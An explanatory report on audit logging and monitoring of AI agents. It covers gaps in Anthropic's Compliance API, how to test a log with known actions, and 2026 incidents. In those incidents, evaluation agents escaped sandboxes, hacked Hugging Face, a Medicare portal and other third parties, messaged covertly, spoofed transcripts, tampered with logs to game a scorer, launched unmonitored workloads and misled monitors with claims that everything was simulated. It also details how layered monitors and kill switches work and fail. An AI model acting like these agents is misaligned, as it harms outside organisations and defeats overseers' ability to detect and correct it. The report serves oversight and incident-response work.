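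| Surface | August beta | Mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork in the desktop app | Covered | Covered |
| Cowork on the web and mobile | Covered | Covered |
| Claude Code in the terminal and desktop app, with an Enterprise sign-in | Covered | Covered |
| Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's cloud | Excluded | Excluded |
| Claude Code with a developer's API key | Excluded | Excluded |
| Claude Code through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services | Excluded | Excluded |
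| Add-ins for Microsoft 365 and Google documents | Not listed | Covered |
| Claude in Chrome and the Claude Science app | Not listed | Covered |
| Claude Tag, the agent for Slack | Not listed | Covered |

Two further exclusions depend on the customer's settings. The API does not return sessions that run on users' computers with zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not keep the content. If an organisation has enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, the API returns local sessions only from Cowork and Claude Code, and Anthropic stores their content for no more than 30 days.

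Access to the Compliance API and the data it returns also depend on the customer's plan. Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* limits the interface to Enterprise customers outside the public sector and customers of the Claude Platform, the company's service for developers. On the Claude Platform, the API does not log what users and models write to each other, according to Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API*. Anthropic's documentation for administrators states that the government version also returns events without conversations. A company could therefore use the Compliance API and still have no transcripts of its agents' work.

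A firm should record log coverage by surface rather than by product, because coverage can differ within one product. When a developer uses Claude Code through her Enterprise account, the session leaves a transcript, but if she runs it through Amazon's cloud, the Compliance API returns nothing. An inventory that lists a single log location for Claude Code would therefore be wrong about some of her sessions.

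Claude Tag also reached customers, on 23 June 2026, before Anthropic's Compliance API covered it. *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security, warned of this gap and directed customers to the logs of the services that Claude Tag connects to. By mid-November, Anthropic had added Claude Tag to the API.

The next product to check is Claude Meetings, which takes notes in video calls. Anthropic began releasing it to business customers on 12 November 2026, and the session documentation does not list it. The API may return its records another way, such as with ordinary chats, but a customer should find out whether it does before inviting the agent to a confidential meeting.

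### What a transcript leaves out

The transcript of a covered session can still lack information that an investigator needs. For sessions on a user's computer, Anthropic builds the transcript from the requests that reach its servers and installs nothing on the device. The transcript therefore contains the user's prompts, Claude's replies, the tool calls and the text of their results, but no independent record of what happened on the computer. If Cowork ran a script that deleted 200 files, the transcript would contain the command, but it would list the files only if the script had printed their names.

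Transcripts omit the model's reasoning, the operator's standing instructions, tool definitions, images and PDFs. By default, the API also cuts each tool input and text result to 10,000 bytes, roughly four pages of English text. A program can request up to about a megabyte, but if it doesn't, the firm's copy may be missing the part of a long command that caused any damage.

Searches can miss information that was recorded. In Cowork and Claude Code, a call to a connected service appears under the tool's name, but Claude Science makes such calls from inside code it runs, so a rule that looks for the tool's name will miss them. Anthropic also assigns the cloud runs of a scheduled Cowork task to an agent instead of a user, so searching by the name of the employee who set up the task misses those runs.

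The API marks some gaps. A message labelled as not captured has no content available, which can mean that Anthropic never stored the content or that its data policies withhold it. If a whole local session is unavailable, the API returns the same error whether the session never existed, its retention period has passed, zero data retention applied or the key has no access to it. An auditor needs other evidence to tell these cases apart.

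Anthropic keeps transcripts of local sessions for six years by default, but it deletes Claude Tag transcripts when someone deletes the Slack channel. A firm that needs Claude Tag transcripts as an audit log should copy them to storage that the channel's members can't alter.

### Why nobody can fill in an unrecorded period

Before August, customers could get a central view of Cowork through OpenTelemetry, a common format for sending logs between systems. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, published with the general release, described exported events for tool calls, files read or modified, and approvals. But Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* warns that "no data flows by default."

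The reason is partly technical. According to Anthropic's monitoring reference, Cowork by default sends these events from the user's computer to a collector, a server that the customer chooses. Until an administrator enters the collector's address, Cowork has nowhere to send them. Cowork reads the setting when a session starts, so a session already under way when the administrator saves the address stays unrecorded.

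Even after the firm enters the address, current versions of the desktop app export only metadata unless the firm also sets a separate policy on each device. If the invented shop used Cowork for refunds, the metadata would show that a refund tool ran successfully at 10:06:40, but not that it paid €84 on order 5519. Even with the policy set, the export leaves out the content of sessions that start on the web or in the mobile app. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, the current version of the March help page, still cautions that OpenTelemetry does not replace audit logging.

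Customers also have to enable the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* states that event recording begins when the customer first enables the API and that Anthropic does not add earlier activity afterwards. For sessions on users' computers, Anthropic captures the conversation for the API as each request passes through its servers, and only while the API is on, so enabling it later doesn't recover earlier conversations.

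According to Anthropic's course for administrators, this restriction applies to activity events and the transcripts of local sessions, which Anthropic captures only while the API is on. It stores chats and cloud sessions with users' accounts whether or not the API is on. If a firm gave its staff Cowork on 1 September and enabled the API on 1 October, it should still be able to fetch September's cloud sessions, unless someone had deleted them, but not September's local sessions.

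An investigator could try to reconstruct a local session from other evidence. The user's computer may hold the conversation, the mail server has the emails and the payment provider has records of the refunds. But the person whose work is under investigation may control the computer, and the mail and payment logs may not show whether she or the agent acted. The investigator would also have to know which computer to examine.

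If a session was already running when recording began, the API lists the first captured request as the start of the session, so a task that began at nine o'clock can appear to have begun at noon. The course therefore recommends turning on recording before employees get access, and it also recommends naming a reviewer.

### Testing a log with known actions

A buyer can check a vendor's log in the same way as Datadog did, by performing known actions and looking for the records. This needs a test agent, harmless data and a list of expected events. The tester should write down each action and its time separately, so that the list of what happened doesn't come from the log under test. The invented shop could use these actions:

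| Test action | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| The agent refunds €1.37 on a test order | Amount, order, agent, customer and result |
| The agent tries to refund €137 and a rule blocks it | The attempted amount and the refusal |
| A member of staff approves a refund | The approver and the exact refund approved |
| An administrator removes the sign-in requirement | The administrator, the time and the new setting |
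| An administrator turns off conversation logging | The same details, in a log that this setting does not control |
| A user cancels a run halfway | The steps completed and a sign that the run was cut short |

Unusual amounts such as €1.37 are easy to find among thousands of real refunds. The tester should wait as long as the vendor says records can take to arrive, because if she checks too early she may report a late record as missing. Anthropic gives one minute for most events in its activity feed, while Datadog allowed a day for Microsoft's audit log.

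She should look for the record where the reviewer will read it, because the firm's own software can lose records too. Anthropic warns that a program that regularly fetches new sessions can permanently skip one that was still being indexed, if each fetch picks up exactly where the previous one left off. The session would then be missing from the firm's copy but present in the vendor's record.

One successful test is weak evidence that a log has no intermittent fault. If a log loses a fraction *q* of events at random, the chance that *n* test events all arrive is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If it loses one event in ten, a single test passes 90% of the time, and a tester needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss. If it loses one in a hundred, the tester needs 299. A script can easily make that many refunds on a test system, but repeating actions that need a person may be impractical.

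The calculation assumes that records are lost at random, which is often untrue. The Microsoft 365 Copilot defect appeared only under certain conditions, so a thousand identical requests could all have produced correct entries. The tester should vary the tasks, files and users as well as repeat requests.

She should also check the fields, especially after an update. Some older versions of Claude's desktop app exported prompts and tool inputs by default. According to Anthropic, updating these versions switches them to exporting only metadata, unless the firm has set a policy. The number of events might not change, so a dashboard that counts them would look normal, but a test that looks for "€1.37" in the record would fail immediately.

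The firm should run the same task on every surface its staff can reach, including those the vendor excludes from its logs. It should expect no records in the Compliance API when staff use Claude Code through Amazon's cloud. If the test confirms this, the firm has a reason to block that route or record its use by other means. Repeating the test later will show whether Anthropic has added logging for it.

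The firm can start with the vendor's documentation when listing expected events, but it should keep its own list of the records it needs. Otherwise, a vendor can make a failed test pass by removing an event from the documentation. Even with this test, the shop still needs to compare its log regularly with the payment provider's list.

How often to test depends on how long a period of doubt the firm can tolerate. If a test event arrives on 1 March but not on 1 April, the firm can't be sure that events of that type were recorded in between. With daily tests, a complete failure would leave about one day in doubt. A contract clause requiring the vendor to report any defect in its logs and the dates affected would also be sensible, since Microsoft did not tell customers about the missing file reads.

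## Agents that ran without monitors: OpenAI's July 2026 incident

A log can pass every test in the previous section and still go unread. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI had kept enough records for investigators to reconstruct much of what the agents did. But according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, the company has acknowledged that its misalignment monitors were not active in those tests. These monitors are meant to detect behaviour that departs from what the company intends, such as deceiving users, acting without authorisation or manipulating a test.

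Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended.

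### Monitored coding agents and unmonitored evaluations

In March 2026, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic was unmonitored, mainly in custom or local set-ups. That figure did not cover evaluations, the tests that OpenAI runs on its models. The invented firm in the first section had a similar gap, because it reviewed the agents that answered questions about opening hours but not most of those that issued refunds.

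The July evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. This makes sense for safeguards that block actions, because blocking them would hide what the model can do, but it wouldn't justify leaving out a monitor that only reads the records, since reading them doesn't change the score.

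OpenAI also claims in its August report that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the company already had suitable tools but hadn't applied them to agents whose task was hacking.

### Four warnings between May and July

Staff and ordinary security tools noticed problems in the evaluations four times before OpenAI connected its agents to the breach. The agents had been leaving messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, which OpenAI had provided for a different purpose.

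| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | No response described |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
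| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the package store, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control | Took the store offline, changed its access rules and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

On 27 June, the alert worked and responders correctly identified the source, but the run continued. Eight days later, after the outage, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered. They lacked this information when cyber evaluations resumed, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes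 that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

An alert therefore needs its own record stating who reviewed it, what they found and why the run was allowed to continue. If that record is attached to the agent or the evaluation, the next responder will find it. On 5 July, such a record could have shown that the outage was the second incident involving the same evaluation and message board.

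### How two companies' records identified the agents

The alert on 19 July gave no indication that Hugging Face was involved. Responders stopped the evaluation and preserved files from an account at an outside service, where the agents had been storing material. The files included login credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two while responding to an attack on its own systems. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account in their evidence.

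Neither company could have made the connection as easily alone. Hugging Face had a record of the attack but did not know which model was behind it, and OpenAI had evidence of misconduct by its agents but had not linked it to a victim. Comparing the two companies' records was like checking the shop's refund log against the payment provider's list, because a different organisation had kept each record.

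Hugging Face's log was useful because the company could search it quickly. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company used an AI model to build a timeline from about 17,600 logged events. Commercial providers' safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, on its own hardware. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. A firm that plans to use AI to analyse its logs after an attack should check beforehand whether its chosen model will analyse them.

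OpenAI gave three outside investigators access to its records so that they could examine the agents' side of the incident. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

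A company also can't rely on people to read everything its agents produce. At ten seconds per message or file, one person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read the 70,000 that these agents produced in seven days. A program could have kept pace, and even a crude one might have reported that supposedly isolated agents were writing to each other.

OpenAI also reviewed the reasoning traces, actions and final outputs of millions of past training and evaluation runs. It could do this because it had kept full records, not only each agent's score on ExploitGym. These records helped the investigation, but because OpenAI had not been monitoring them, they did not help it detect the incident sooner.

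### What the records could not settle

The agents' motive remains less certain than their actions. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that they were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's investigators reconstructed a somewhat different motive, which was to understand how ExploitGym's scoring program worked.

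In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better score, but the fixes differ. Removing the answers from public datasets might help if the agents wanted the answers, but if they wanted to deceive the scoring program, OpenAI would need to make that program harder to fool. The evidence for a motive comes largely from what the agents wrote, and reasoning traces are weak evidence of why a model acted.

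Some of the transcripts were also unreliable as records of a run. noze reports that 7% of those examined were spoofed. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, adds that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to trick the scorer. Both findings are further reasons to keep the audit log out of the agent's reach.

Greenblatt's count of about 1,200 agents covers only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI defined as the incident, so it excludes agents that used the earlier message board only in May and June. The investigators state that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They were still limited to the records OpenAI had kept, and they had six days to read them.

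Statements that something did not happen are harder to verify. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the agents' activity on Hugging Face in May was connected to the July attack. It also found no evidence that the agents harmed the outside service where they stored files, beyond using one customer's account. Both statements may well be true, but they are only as reliable as the logs they are based on. Many research jobs also shared one login for the package store, so OpenAI could not tell from the login alone which agent had used it.

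### Which workloads OpenAI monitors since October

On 29 October, OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which describes a much larger monitoring system. Diario TI's account of the post describes the system's coverage by model and by workload (a kind of computing job, such as a training run or an evaluation).

OpenAI applies its fullest monitoring to models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. It monitors all their evaluations, all environments in which they use tools, and all their reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. It also monitors all internal traffic from Codex, its programming agent.

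Monitoring covers most workloads for other models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, probably belongs to this group. If so, the October post does not guarantee that a future evaluation of a similar model would be monitored. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, states more broadly that the company monitors frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

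Customers get a narrower version of this monitoring, which covers outside tool use by models that cross OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber ability. The system can pause a conversation and send an alert to a business customer, but it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. Coverage also depends on the access route. In the API, the system monitors requests with tools through the newer Responses interface but not requests through Chat Completions. A customer would therefore have to record coverage separately for each route, as with Claude Code.

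### From cheap screening to investigation

Having a capable model read every step of every agent would be expensive, so OpenAI's system starts with a cheap check and uses more expensive ones on cases that look suspicious. Diario TI and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describe the system's four layers in similar terms.

The check that needs the least computing power uses activation probes, small programs that detect worrying patterns in the numbers a model computes internally. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as many cases as possible, even if that produces many false alarms. When a probe flags something, another AI model checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning trace and tool calls for deception, unauthorised actions or manipulation of the evaluation.

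If this reviewer is also suspicious, an investigative agent examines the whole history of the run. It can check what the evaluation was supposed to measure, and write and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security, where someone may need to intervene, and for alignment, where the behaviour may be worth studying. For sensitive workloads, an automated investigation then compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person. This is a sensible precaution, because some of the transcripts in the incident were spoofed.

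If the probes miss a new kind of misbehaviour, no later stage will catch it, and the absence of alerts will look like good conduct. OpenAI is still studying whether the probes detect unfamiliar misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of unflagged traffic. This sample will miss most individual failures in that traffic, but it may reveal a type of failure that the probes repeatedly fail to detect.

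According to NDTV Profit, all frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the model reviewer, so the 5% sample does not apply to them. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free space in its memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart, which would limit how much an agent could do between reviews on a long task.

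The monitors review an agent's records without pausing it, so the agent can act before anyone has read the relevant record. Diario TI explains that OpenAI runs the monitors separately from training and does not lower a model's reward when they flag it. The company fears that a model punished for revealing misconduct in its reasoning trace would learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it, an effect it has observed in earlier research. OpenAI also says that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning traces reveal, which could make the reviewers' work harder.

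### When an alert reaches a person

The highest-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. But because of false alarms, OpenAI does not let alerts from every workload wake someone up.

| Workload | First check | When alerts can page a person |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Model reviewer | At any hour |
| Internal Codex traffic | Model reviewer | Paging switched off |
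| Other monitored internal work | Probes, plus the 5% sample | Working hours |

These differences matter as much as coverage. OpenAI monitors all internal Codex traffic, but alerts about it page nobody, so a reader who knew only the coverage figure could greatly overestimate how quickly someone would respond. A firm's own inventory should record whether each agent has a monitor, who receives its alerts, and at what hours.

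OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This seems better than more paging, because an agent can keep working at three in the morning, and a pause gives staff time to read the evidence when they arrive.

### The replay and the September escape

OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors running to find out whether the new system would have helped in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the actual incident.

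OpenAI ran this replay itself and has published no independent validation. The replay was also an easier test than an unfamiliar incident would be, because OpenAI already knew the July incident in detail and had improved its methods for finding the behaviour seen in it. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring, but only the version in use until 21 July, before the expansion.

The break-in began on 11 July, so an alert a little over 30 hours earlier suggests that the "first escape" was the sandbox escape that OpenAI's August report dates to the night of 9 July. The same report says agents had already reached the public internet on 8 July. The replayed alert may therefore have come about a day after the agents first got online, though still well before they harmed anyone outside OpenAI.

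Even a prompt alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it quickly. 9 July was a Thursday, and under the paging rules in the table, an alert from an evaluation that night would probably have waited until Friday morning, which would still have been in time. If the agents had escaped on a Friday evening, the alert might have waited until Monday, by which time a similar attack could have been over. On 27 June, the responders who read an alert had let the run continue.

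A real event in September is better evidence because OpenAI did not know about it in advance. During a training run, a model reached the live internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

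Eighteen minutes is a great improvement on nine days. But the September event happened in frontier training, the only workload where an alert can page someone at any hour, so the result may not apply to evaluations or coding agents. One success also doesn't show how often the monitors work, because OpenAI's account would not include an escape they missed. Diario TI notes that the October post gives no detection rates. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, accepts that the company's monitors may miss misbehaviour and that its measurements depend on what those monitors can detect.

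ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, an outside assessor, will examine both alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The assessment should show more about the strongest part of the system than about the workloads with less coverage.

### Monitoring the work that agents start

An agent can start other agents, scheduled tasks or computing jobs, and the monitor on the first agent does not necessarily cover their activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitored agents launched some workloads that ran without monitoring.

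This kind of gap can make a coverage figure far too high. Suppose a firm monitors all 100 runs that its staff start in a day, and each of those runs starts three more without a monitor. The firm believes its coverage is 100%, but it monitors 100 of 400 runs, or 25%. It won't find the other 300 through its agent inventory if the inventory lists only agents that people deployed.

Work started by an agent should therefore inherit the monitoring of the run that started it. If the invented shop's refund agent starts a second agent to write to 300 customers about a faulty kettle, the second agent needs its own identity and a record of the run that launched it. It should send its records to the same protected log and run under the same monitor or a stricter one. The first agent should not have permission to change these settings. The firm should block any launch through a route it can't monitor,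 such as one the vendor excludes from its logs.

This check belongs in a system that all work must pass through. If it were only a written instruction to the agent, the agent would be responsible for its own supervision. OpenAI plans to require a monitoring safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that falls short.

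*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how such a stop works in Control Room, a system that OpenAI announced on 9 November. When a research job starts, its code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. A job that involves agents must also be linked to an approved safety case. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor has requested a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated and the engine produces no more output for it.

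OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code is spread across many teams and changes often, while every request for model output passes through a few central programs. A team therefore can't remove the check by rewriting its own job. The Insider adds that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside Control Room, which is necessary because the system can't stop a job that never contacts it.

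The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the engine briefly stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests. If the shop's agent were wrongly issuing a refund every two seconds, it could issue another 17 before a similar system stopped it. Blocking model output also may not halt a script the agent has already started or cancel a payment it has already sent. The shop would also need to revoke the agent's access to the payment provider.

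OpenAI also stops training work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). An automatic stop suits a rule this clear, because no training job should be online at all. Few of the shop's rules are that simple, but a program can detect a missing monitor just as easily, so there is little reason to wait for a person to decide whether to stop the agent.

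A smaller firm could build a version of this without access to an inference engine. If all its agents reach their models through one company server, the server can refuse requests from any run that lacks a registered owner, log location and monitor. The firm can also issue payment and database credentials only to registered runs and have the credentials expire after an hour. An unregistered agent might still start, but it could not do much damage.

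The firm must then decide what happens when the checking system breaks down. Control Room denies all requests if it becomes unavailable, which engineers call failing closed. With this arrangement, a fault in a shop's monitoring software would stop customer service. A reasonable compromise would be to let agents keep answering questions during an outage but block refunds, cancellations and anything else that changes a record.

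## Failures found late: Anthropic's evaluations and the Medicare portal

OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Other failures in 2026 stayed undiscovered for weeks or months, even though the companies had stored records of them. Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems as early as January, and an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June. Both companies found out only when they searched old runs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July but learned of it within days because a security alert went off.

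Detection time is only part of the delay before the people affected hear of a failure. The organisation then has to work out which run did what, and to whom, before it can tell them.

### What Anthropic searched, and why

OpenAI disclosed its models' escape on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own records two days later. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The models were told they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left a connection open in environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation company, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

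Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified three incidents the next day. Six runs had broken into the systems of three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

In four of the runs, a model took login credentials from one company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the fifth, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the sixth, a model broke into a company's web application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

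The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything, so Anthropic could not have relied on a complaint. The public registry hosting the malicious software removed it automatically after about an hour, but Anthropic did not learn of the incident until it ran its own search.

Many of the transcripts had probably gone unread until then. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It doesn't give the size of the sample. If it was 10%, an incident confined to one run had a 10% chance of being sampled, and the incident with four runs had a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of having at least one of them sampled. The automated review could still have missed an incident in a sampled transcript.

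### The case that the first search missed

On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January. The July search used AI agents to save time and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling records for METR, which was preparing an outside investigation.

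The figure of 141,006 therefore included only the runs Anthropic had searched and left out others that mattered, just as the invented firm's inventory listed only 32 of its 40 agents.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training environments and other work. A program first selected the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

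Finding all four is encouraging but doesn't prove that the search was thorough. A search with a 75% chance of finding each such incident will still find all four about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). Anthropic also knew about the four cases when it ran the search. The first program looked for internet access, so it could have missed a failure that stayed inside the company's own systems.

Reading a transcript isn't always enough either. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, designed to review records after a run, on the first three incidents. In the run where Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious software, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning trace contained repeated claims that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

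Removing the reasoning would not suit every case. The same monitor would probably have missed the run that stopped by itself if the model had not written that it had caused harm. A firm could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning trace, and investigate if either version raises an alert. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly invalid justifications in simulated repeats of the UK institute's incident and warns that these could make monitoring harder.

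### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agent was researching medical spending for an internal test when it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gives the date as 18 June. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), put it at about 4 to 5 am on 19 June. Both dates can be correct, because it was still 18 June in the US.

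The agent read non-public material, including parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI started a review of old runs after the Hugging Face attack and discovered the Medicare incident during that review. According to the tabled documents, the review spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

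OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff found the email the following afternoon, more than 35 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

It is unclear what the portal's own logs recorded. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the site had blocked the agent before it found a way round, so the server evidently refused some requests. If the server logged those refusals, the agency needs a person or program to review them; otherwise, it needs better logging first.

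### An alert while the runs were under way

The UK institute ran a cyber evaluation 122 times between 25 and 28 July, using seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but a person rejected it. The institute has found no real-world harm from these actions.

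The discovery came from a security alert, not a planned review of the transcripts. Shivam writes in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. A connection through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, triggered the alert. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, and the institute published its findings on 4 August.

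The institute was partly lucky that its alert went off, because it had allowed internet access and an agent using only ordinary web connections might not have triggered it. Anthropic's agents were supposed to be offline, so it could have used a much simpler rule that flagged any connection to a public address as a fault. Each run in its four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even an alert an hour late could have cut most of them short.

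### Detection, understanding and notification compared

Where a source gives only the month of a start or discovery, the ranges in this table allow for any day in that month. "Understanding" means knowing which runs did what and to whom, because that is enough to warn the people affected.

| Case | Action to detection | Detection to understanding | Understanding to notification |
|---|---|---|---|
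| Anthropic, found in July | 84 to 113 days for the earliest incidents; unknown for any later ones | About one day | Three days for two organisations; unknown for the third |
| Anthropic, found in August | 182 to 242 days | Unknown | Unknown, but complete by 9 September |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 43 to 54 days | Unknown | Unknown; 29 to 40 days from detection to the email |
| UK institute | About three days at most | Seven days at most | Unknown for the people targeted |

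In Anthropic's cases, nearly all the delay came before detection, so faster analysis would have made little difference. OpenAI also lost about a month after detection, during which the portal's owner didn't know that it had a vulnerability to fix. OpenAI's explanation may be reasonable, but the company could have warned the owner early and said that it was still checking the facts.

An early notice may need correcting. On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It also reported that the model in the first incident had deleted records, which the July account had not mentioned. But waiting until September for a better account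 would have left the affected companies with stolen credentials for another six weeks.

Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* says that OpenAI agents also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters had. A firm should decide in advance who will contact an affected outsider and how soon. That person should also ask for confirmation that someone has read the notice, because the Medicare email went unnoticed for more than a day.

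### How long the records had to last

An investigator can use a record only if the firm keeps it for longer than it takes to detect the failure and then stop deletion. The results below apply three common-sounding retention periods to these cases, not the organisations' actual periods. The portal may not have recorded the intrusion, so its log here is hypothetical.

| Record | Age at detection | Kept for 30 days | Kept for 90 days | Kept for six months |
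|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's April runs | 84 to 113 days | Deleted | Deleted, unless from the last week of April | Available |
| Anthropic's January run | 182 to 242 days | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |
| OpenAI's Medicare run | 43 to 54 days | Deleted | Available | Available |
| The Medicare portal's log | 84 days | Deleted | Available for six more days | Available |
| The UK institute's runs | Three days at most | Available | Available | Available |

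With a 30-day retention period, Anthropic would have lost April's transcripts by the end of May, nearly two months before it began its search. A six-month period would have preserved them, but January's would have expired by 31 July. If the January run took place in the last week of the month, its transcript would still have existed during the July search, but the search would have missed it anyway.

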